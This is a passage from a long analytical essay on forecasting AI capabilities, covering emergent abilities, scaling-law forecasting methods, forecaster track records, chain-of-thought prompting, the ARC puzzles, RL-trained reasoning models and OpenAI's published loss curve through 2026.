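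OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict, giving the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect. The model reads about a bet, including the odds and the outcome, and must judge whether taking it was the right decision. Someone who accepts terrible odds and happens to win still made a bad decision. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to score poorly. Instead, OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

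### Loss thresholds

One way to look for a missing ability is to ask how low the loss must fall before it appears. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. Their approach can be turned into a forecast as follows:

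1. Save copies of the models during training, and record each copy's loss and its scores on the tests of interest.
2. Plot the scores against the loss. Models of different sizes fall on roughly the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time does about as well as a larger one with the same loss.
3. Find the loss $\eta$ at which a score first rises above chance.
4. Use a scaling law to calculate how many parameters $N$ a model needs to reach that loss.

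For a fixed amount of training text, the last step gives

$$N \ge N_0(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are constants fitted to the data. If $\alpha_N$ were 0.3, an ability whose threshold was half as far above $L_\infty$ as another's would need a model about ten times as large.

Scores improved from the start on eight of the 12 tests. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

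Du and colleagues also checked whether smoother scoring would remove the thresholds, as the mirage argument suggests, and found that it did not on the two exams. The Brier score, summed over the four options, improved before the threshold, but only toward 0.75, the score a model gets by giving every option 25%. The models were becoming less confident in their guesses without getting better at finding the right answer, as in the multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined.

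Researchers cannot use the method to predict when a model will first cross a threshold, because they only learn where the threshold is once a model has crossed it. After that, they can predict which other models trained on the same text will cross it. Du and colleagues wrote that researchers cannot predict these abilities by extending the trend from models with a higher loss, and that larger models may not reveal any further thresholds.

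### Fine-tuning small models

Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley wanted a warning before any model had crossed the threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they showed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more training examples make it appear in weaker models still. A student who could pass an exam after a week of tutoring is probably closer to passing without help than one who would need a year. The method works in a similar way:

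1. Take saved copies of a model that can't yet do the task.
2. Fine-tune them on different amounts of task data, including small sets of a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data $D$, estimate the pretraining loss $E(D)$ at which accuracy starts to rise.
4. Fit a curve to those estimates, with constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$:

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

5. Follow the curve down to the few examples that a user would put in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

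The team fitted the curve to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. They then withheld the stronger copies to see how early the method could predict the threshold. The method gave a lead of 4.3 times the training computation on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a common-sense test.

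A lead of this size would have been somewhat useful in 2020. Three-digit addition first appeared in a version of GPT-3 that used only about twice the computation of the next smaller one, so fine-tuning the smaller models might have shown that the ability was about to appear. Fine-tuning wouldn't have predicted how well the largest version could add, because the method only estimates the scale at which an ability appears.

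The researchers also made one forecast they couldn't check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in a difficult test called APPS. The researchers predicted that a similar model trained on the same data would start to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

### Hints and small experiments in 2026

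In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reported a much longer lead. The team, at Stanford, gave weak models part of the answer. One version of the method shows a model the beginning of a worked solution, another shows the solution with random words hidden, and a third lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly as the amount of help $H$ increases, even in models that score near zero on their own. Leaving out terms for the highest and lowest possible scores, the researchers fitted

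$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}$$

where $C$ is now the logarithm of training computation or model size, and the $\beta$s are fitted constants. To forecast a large model's ordinary score, they entered its size and set $H$ to zero.

They tested this on GSM8K with a family of models trained for research on scaling. They used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to forecast the score of a model trained with $10^{23}$, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

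This is the best support so far for the reply that the surprises were predictable. But the large models already existed, so the researchers could compare versions of the method against known results. The forecasts also needed repeated training runs. With only one run at each size, the average error in the GSM8K experiment rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, as one would expect if chance differences between runs matter. The method also requires worked solutions, which van Adrichem and colleagues expect to be harder to supply for tests that the best models haven't already mastered.

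The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What the small models must show | Lead in computation | Registered in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates (OpenAI) | Occasional success on every problem | 1,000-fold | Yes |
| Loss thresholds (Du and colleagues) | At least one model above chance | None before the first crossing | No |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Success after fine-tuning | 1.9- to 4.3-fold | Only the APPS forecast |
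| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Success with help | Up to about 1,000-fold within 3 points | No |

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain why such work often fails. They found that scaling laws for loss hold even among models with 4 million parameters, but only if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. When they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no law, and they needed 256 combinations to estimate one accurately. Even then, independent estimates agreed near the data but diverged when extended to much larger models.

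They advise using small experiments to compare designs. Two models that learn from the same data and reach the same loss should have similar abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. So after four years of work, the gap that Ganguli and colleagues described remains, although it has narrowed for tests that come with answers.

### What human forecasters expected

Human forecasters can use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a rumor of a better training method. In 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems the group had created. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and at least one person had told the group that the dataset was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do.

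*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the forecasters had expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they had expected 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by a group with a good track record, and the 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

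The forecasters' error on MATH depended heavily on timing. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Scale was not the only cause of the jump, since Google had also trained Minerva further on mathematical text. The forecasters failed to foresee a large gain from combining familiar methods, which counts against the ceiling claim's third premise more than its second.

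Forecasts improved with practice. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked his own published predictions. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the record was now 69.6%, and underestimated it on MMLU, but both results were well within his expected range. He had also correctly predicted that most of the gain on MMLU would come from scaling up. However, models were already scoring about 50% on MATH when he made his predictions, so he was forecasting the growth of an ability they had already shown.

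A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%.

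These forecasters were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024. It actually cost $7.50. The Olympiad result came after developers had begun using RL to train models to reason at length, so it is better evidence that experts misjudge ordinary refinements than that they misjudge scaling alone.

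A different group predicted AI progress in 2025 much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
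| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, and the one for software repairs was too high. The forecast for hacking, the test most relevant to danger, was the furthest off. Some forecasters thought the hacking tasks would be hard, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores.

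Some people foresaw much more. Williams contrasts the superforecasters' 2.3% with a scenario for AI up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and says the scenario has held up surprisingly well. That weakens any claim that nobody could have known, but it's only modest evidence that such forecasting is reliable, because readers tend to remember a scenario that came true and forget those that didn't.

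### Surprises that never came

The same bias affects the scaling objection. People still talk about GPT-3's arithmetic, but few remember the tasks that larger models failed to master despite researchers' expectations. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. The rest may improve suddenly, get worse or follow no clear pattern, so looking only at the sudden improvements gives a misleading picture.

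Contests reduce this problem because the organizers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In Steinhardt's first contest, progress was faster than expected on three benchmarks and slower on the fourth, which tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberately misleading pictures. This matters for safety because it suggests that ability can grow faster than reliability.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten forecasts that the blog's author had made in January. In each of five areas, the author had given AI about an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. By August, several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad. No AI agent had organized a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could organize a birthday party for about 20, which was one of the easier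 tasks. The author judged that overall progress was 30% to 50% faster than forecast, but noted that tasks that are easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger models do worse. It produced eleven such tasks, including Hindsight Neglect. Wei and other Google researchers then tested the eleven on PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As the models grew, scores fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse on four.

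So a downward trend, like a score of zero, is weak evidence of a permanent limit. But any tally of what scaling has done should also include the four tasks that didn't recover. Because the contest selected for failure, the proportion of its tasks that recovered isn't an estimate for tasks in general.

### Abilities nobody has listed

All these forecasts began with a task that someone had already chosen, but a model may also have abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues found, for example, that language models became better at recommending products as they grew, although they had very little explicit training data for that task. They also described AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Its makers had narrowed the model's purpose without removing its other abilities, and players discovered that the right inputs could get the game to discuss any topic.

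Forecasters asked about a specific danger can still focus on the wrong ability. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI found that many forecasters had doubted that models could devise truly new threats. They were probably right, but a model could also reach the high rating by giving useful help to people with only basic training, and the forecasters underestimated how soon a model would do that.

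The reply that surprising abilities were predictable in hindsight is therefore strongest for a known test with known answers, where hints or fine-tuning might have revealed many of those abilities early. It is weaker for dangerous agency, which requires many skills to work together over long tasks. Snell and colleagues warned that fine-tuning on a single task may reveal less about such combinations. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest giving an agent part of a successful run and letting it finish the task, but they haven't yet tried this.

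## Step-by-step reasoning and the ARC puzzles

In 2020, GPT-3 could solve many arithmetic word problems if it wrote out its working first, but OpenAI did not report this ability. Most researchers learned of it only in January 2022, when a team at Google published a way to bring it out. Scaling had improved the model more than anyone had measured. By contrast, models stayed bad at the ARC puzzles through years of scaling, and mastered them only after developers changed how they trained the models.

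### Worked examples in the prompt

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google changed the examples in the prompt without changing the models. Until then, arithmetic prompts had typically paired each example question with only its answer. The team added a short solution before each answer and called the intermediate steps a chain of thought. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. With worked solutions in the examples, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and got 9.

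Step-by-step reasoning could help because a transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. To answer immediately, it must complete every step of the problem in one pass through its layers. If it writes out the steps first, each result becomes part of its input, and later tokens can build on it.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the grade-school problems mentioned earlier, and on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems. All prompts contained examples.

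| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, bare answers | GSM8K, with working | MultiArith, bare answers | MultiArith, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 32.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 44.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
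| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

As LaMDA grew almost seventyfold, its MultiArith score rose from 1.8% to 44.9% when the models wrote out their reasoning, but barely changed when they gave only an answer. Someone who saw only the answer-only scores would have concluded that scale does nothing for this kind of reasoning. The smallest LaMDA models did worse when they wrote out their steps, because the steps were fluent but illogical.

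The team's figures for GPT-3 are harder to interpret, because the largest version had received different extra training from the smaller ones. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested the original models in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. On MultiArith, the version with 175 billion parameters scored 8.1% when the examples in the prompt gave only answers and 44.3% when they also showed the working. The version with 6.7 billion parameters scored 4.0% and 6.3%. So the ability was present in a model OpenAI had described twenty months before the Google paper. Later training also mattered, since two subsequent versions of the largest GPT-3 scored 36.8% and 93.0% on the same test.

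Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the improvement, using the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K. The model scored 6.5% when it gave only the answer and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning steps. It scored 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, where it could help the model recall relevant facts but not calculate the answer. When it wrote only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%. The model evidently needed to write the steps in words before answering.

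They then read 45 of the wrong solutions from the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters. In 20 it had misunderstood the question, and in 18 it had left out a step. The largest PaLM avoided many errors of both kinds. When asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one converted the feet to inches and then divided.

Researchers have trained networks to write out their steps since at least 2017. In 2020, some players of AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, found that a character could do sums if they made it explain each step. The Google paper showed in 2022 that a large enough model can write out steps without being specially trained to do so.

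### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues found that the examples weren't necessary. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. For a later version of GPT-3, this raised the MultiArith score from 17.7% to 78.7% and the GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7%. But on a test of everyday common sense, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, often because the model selected several options instead of one.

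The exact wording also mattered somewhat. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that searched for a better sentence and found a longer one that also mentions being sure of the right answer. The new sentence raised the two scores to 82.0% and 43.0%.

The largest PaLM model's scores on the GSM8K problems varied widely with the method of testing. Asked directly, it solved 12.5% of them. It solved 43.0% with the added sentence, and 70.1% when the researchers also sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. With worked examples and the same kind of vote, it solved 74.4%. Its parameters were identical each time, so someone who only asked it directly would have seen it solve about a sixth as many problems as it could.

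A test score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability, and people may discover the full ability long after release. This complicates safety testing, because a company that has published a model's parameters can't take them back if somebody later finds a better way to use the model. It also complicates arguments about ceilings, since the flat trend in bare-answer scores came largely from how researchers asked the questions. Adding a sentence to the prompt raised the scores, and that hardly counts as a fundamentally new idea.

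### The first ARC puzzles

Chollet published his puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of small colored grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. In one of the simpler puzzles, the "before" grids contain green outlines, some closed and some with gaps. In the "after" grids, yellow squares fill the closed outlines and the rest stay empty. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering earlier puzzles helps less than on most tests. The rules require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

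People find most of these puzzles easy, but language models did terribly, and scaling them up helped only a little. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post by the foundation that Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, gives scores of 0% for GPT-3, near 0% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-4o. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much training computation as GPT-3. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5, which was much larger again, reached only about 10%.

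The stall was not quite complete. In September 2024, *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a post by ARC Prize, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14%, nearly three times GPT-4o's 5%, although it wasn't a reasoning model either. The same post reports that Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the example pairs. GPT-4o could clearly help solve more puzzles when something else checked its work. But ARC Prize also points out that brute-force search can solve at least half of the puzzles without AI, so the 43% is weak evidence about reasoning.

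OpenAI had just released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. It scored 18% on the ARC puzzles. In a post with the heading "New ideas still needed," ARC Prize judged that such systems had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, and would still struggle with problems that required entirely new reasoning.

Three months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation per puzzle. Chollet wrote on behalf of ARC Prize, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

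The higher score took 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which used about 57 million tokens and cost $4,560 per puzzle. A person would do the same work for about $5. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and nobody outside the company tested a version without that training. ARC Prize confirmed that the o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 53% at its medium setting, which was still ten times GPT-4o's score.

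### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI did not publish o3's training method. The best-documented example from that period is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek started from its own base model, with 671 billion parameters, and trained it with RL on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. It gave the model no examples of good reasoning. One round of training works like this:

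1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example 16. A template tells it to put its reasoning between two markers and its answer after them.
2. A program checks each answer. A correct answer earns a reward, and there is a small extra reward for using the markers properly.
3. The training program compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group and calculates an "advantage":

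$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. It adjusts the parameters so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative one less likely. A limit keeps each adjustment small.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The right answers then have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore only works on problems the model already solves occasionally, and those first successes have to come from pretraining.

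DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The base model got 15.6% right on average. After RL, R1-Zero got 71.0%, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. R1-Zero had begun to check its work and start again when something looked wrong, which nobody had shown it how to do. It often mixed languages in the middle of a solution, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning when it trained the better-known R1.

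In the December post, Chollet had listed two limits of o3. One was that such a system couldn't learn to reason on its own and relied on chains of thought that human experts had written and labeled. A month later, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which used no such data.

### Whether RL adds abilities or draws them out

R1-Zero may have improved because RL taught it new ways to reason, or because RL made it almost always use a way of reasoning that it had previously used only occasionally. Which explanation is right affects how much credit belongs to pretraining, and so to scale.

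Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for the second explanation in April 2025. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model might solve an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. If RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, the trained model averages 45% on a single attempt, against 11% for the base model. Given 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the easy one.

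Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. They concluded that the RL methods then in use made models more efficient without giving them reasoning that the base models lacked.

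An experiment from May 2025 supports them. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematical model from the Qwen family with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the training must have strengthened habits that Qwen already had. The effect was mostly absent from models in other families, and later researchers suspected that Qwen had seen some of the test problems in pretraining, so the result may not tell us much about RL in general.

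One reply to Yue is that when base models succeeded only after many attempts, it was often by luck. Answers in the American contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may hit the right one by bad reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained models generally stayed ahead however many attempts each model got. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how often it tried.

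Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran perhaps the most informative test in September 2025. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names so that it couldn't have met them in pretraining. They then used RL to train it to apply two of these operations in succession. The model learned to combine more than two, which it hadn't practiced, while ordinary training on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The RL-trained model was putting known pieces together in new ways, which Chollet thought language models couldn't do.

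Short RL training on familiar problems seems mostly to bring out abilities a model already has, while longer training on varied problems can probably add new ones, at least in small models. This distinction matters less for agents, because errors compound over the steps of a long task, and a model that reasons well only occasionally will almost never finish one. An agent therefore has to reason dependably to be useful or dangerous, whether that counts as a new ability or an improvement to an old one. The exception is work where a program can easily check each attempt, because a rare success is then enough.

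### The second and third versions

In March 2025, ARC Prize replaced its puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. It had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the new set, and the released o3 scored about 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's contest reached 24%. ARC Prize says the computing for this cost only 20 cents per puzzle. The common approach that year was a "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and improves it.

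The large companies progressed faster. According to IntuitionLabs, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% by February 2026. By December, Faisal (2026) had reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that an open-source system that runs offline won the contest with 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games with no instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Chollet (2026) introduced the games and reported that people can solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one common failure in which a model correctly saw what a single action had done but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked.

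| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | | |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5% | | |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 18% | | |
| o3 preview (December 2024) | 75.7–87.5% | | |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | | 84.6% | |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | | | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 92.5% | 72.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | | | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The scores for Opus 4.8 come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which called 1.5% a record.

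As with chain-of-thought prompting, changing how a model was run raised some of the low scores on the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done puzzlingly badly. The official test setup didn't let the model keep its reasoning from one turn to the next. When OpenAI let it do so and turned on a feature that condenses a long history, the score tripled. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

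The two figures for GPT-6 Astra come from different memory setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the standard setup, in which the model can keep only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9% for the setup with OpenAI's own memory features. With those features, it scored 96.7% even when the reasoning setting was "none". Faisal reports that by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a perfect score under such conditions.

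Astra also used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize, which made the test, had expected that an AI that solved a game would still need many more moves than a person.

The first version of the puzzles lasted about five years, the second about eleven months and the third six months. Some of that acceleration comes from companies treating the puzzles as a target. A Fast Company article reposted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* quotes the complaint that their work on ARC-AGI-2 amounted to "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. In the same article, Chollet expected the same to happen with ARC-AGI-3, though at greater expense. If the companies generated thousands of similar games for training, a high score is weaker evidence of how a model handles something unfamiliar.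 How far OpenAI did this with Astra is not public.

### Two readings of the plateau

The first five years support the skeptics. Anyone who said in 2020 that larger versions of GPT-3 would not solve ARC was right, even after a very large increase in scale. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still maintained in December 2025 that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization." In his account of o3, he said that nobody could have got its results by putting more computation into GPT-4, and that "Further progress is about new ideas." On this reading, a new idea overcame a limit that scaling had reached.

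Opponents answer that the idea was hardly new. By March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had published STaR, a method in which a model writes out solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer and trains on them. RL is decades older. OpenAI's Nat McAleese attributed o3 to further scaling of RL beyond o1, rather than to another invention. The timing also counts against anyone who expected a long wait, since o3's result came six months after Chollet complained in June 2024 that OpenAI had delayed AGI.

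They add that the idea worked because pretraining had prepared the models for it, and DeepSeek's experience mostly supports this. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on the American contest. It later put the computing cost of R1-Zero's RL at about $200,000, compared with $5.6 million for the base model. Other groups soon got similar methods to work on small Qwen models whose pretraining included a lot of mathematics, so size isn't the whole explanation. Knowledge from pretraining seems to have mattered most, and scale is one way to increase it.

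The opponents' case has a gap, however, because the documented method explains the jump in mathematics much better than the jump on ARC. R1-Zero scored only 14% on the first ARC puzzles, well short of o3. The rest of their case depends on OpenAI's brief remarks about an unpublished system that had practiced on similar puzzles. Astra doesn't settle the matter, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits a combination of pretraining, RL and alignment work.

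If the skeptics' reading is right, more pretraining would not have been enough for this one capacity at any price companies had paid. That supports the ceiling claim's second premise, at least for scaling alone. But the claim also needs its third premise, that ordinary refinements won't supply what is missing. On either reading, the refinement that produced the improvement was RL on written reasoning, which several laboratories managed within months of one another. A skeptic can call that a fundamentally new idea, but this leaves the version of the claim that gives little reassurance.

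The opponents' reading does more to weaken the claim that dangerous agents need new ideas, although it attributes less to scaling alone. If a small change in training can bring out abilities that pretrained models already hold, a plateau on a test is weak evidence of how large the missing idea is. From 2020 to 2024, the ARC scores looked much as they would have if the missing piece had been a new theory of intelligence.

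Of the abilities so far, the one that ARC-AGI-3 measures comes closest to agency, because the player has to explore, discover a goal and plan for it. But the games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal that its designer chose. ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. On the day Astra's scores appeared, Marcus asked how it would do on ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet managed any of them.

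## OpenAI's loss curve and the mathematics of 2026

When Chollet argued in December 2025 that pretraining had plateaued on true generalization, outsiders had little way to tell how pretraining itself was going, because companies kept the loss of their best models secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. The loss had barely changed between early 2023 and late 2025. It then fell steeply in 2026, the same year AI models began to solve famous open problems in mathematics.

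Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures to support an argument about where AI's abilities come from. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the techniques in modern AI, though each may seem to target its own capability, only harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a program to compress a very large body of data. A good compressor is also a good predictor. If a model gives the next token a probability of $p$, a computer can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions make a smaller file.

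If he is right, the pretraining loss is a good guide to how capable AI can become, whatever developers later do with RL. That would support people who credit scale, but only partly, because better data and methods also lower the loss.

### From 0.99 to 0.76

OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It reports the loss under the name log-perplexity. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, the geometric mean (a kind of average) of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens.

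| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

An improvement from 40% to 47% compounds over a long text. The model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical run of 20 tokens about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 does ($e^{20 \times 0.15}$). Over 100 tokens, the factor is more than three million. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower the loss, so these figures don't include whatever a model gains by reasoning before it answers.

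Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades. Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

Outsiders could hardly have done so, since OpenAI had never shown them the loss values. The remark applies better to OpenAI's own researchers, who watched these numbers for years. Their best-known advance forecast of an ability, for GPT-4, covered short programming problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. Pachocki matched mathematics to a loss of 0.76 only after a model had reached it. The research on loss thresholds in small models could likewise locate a threshold only after some model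 had crossed it. Pachocki has now forecast "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he hasn't named any, so the forecast will be hard to score.

### The open problems

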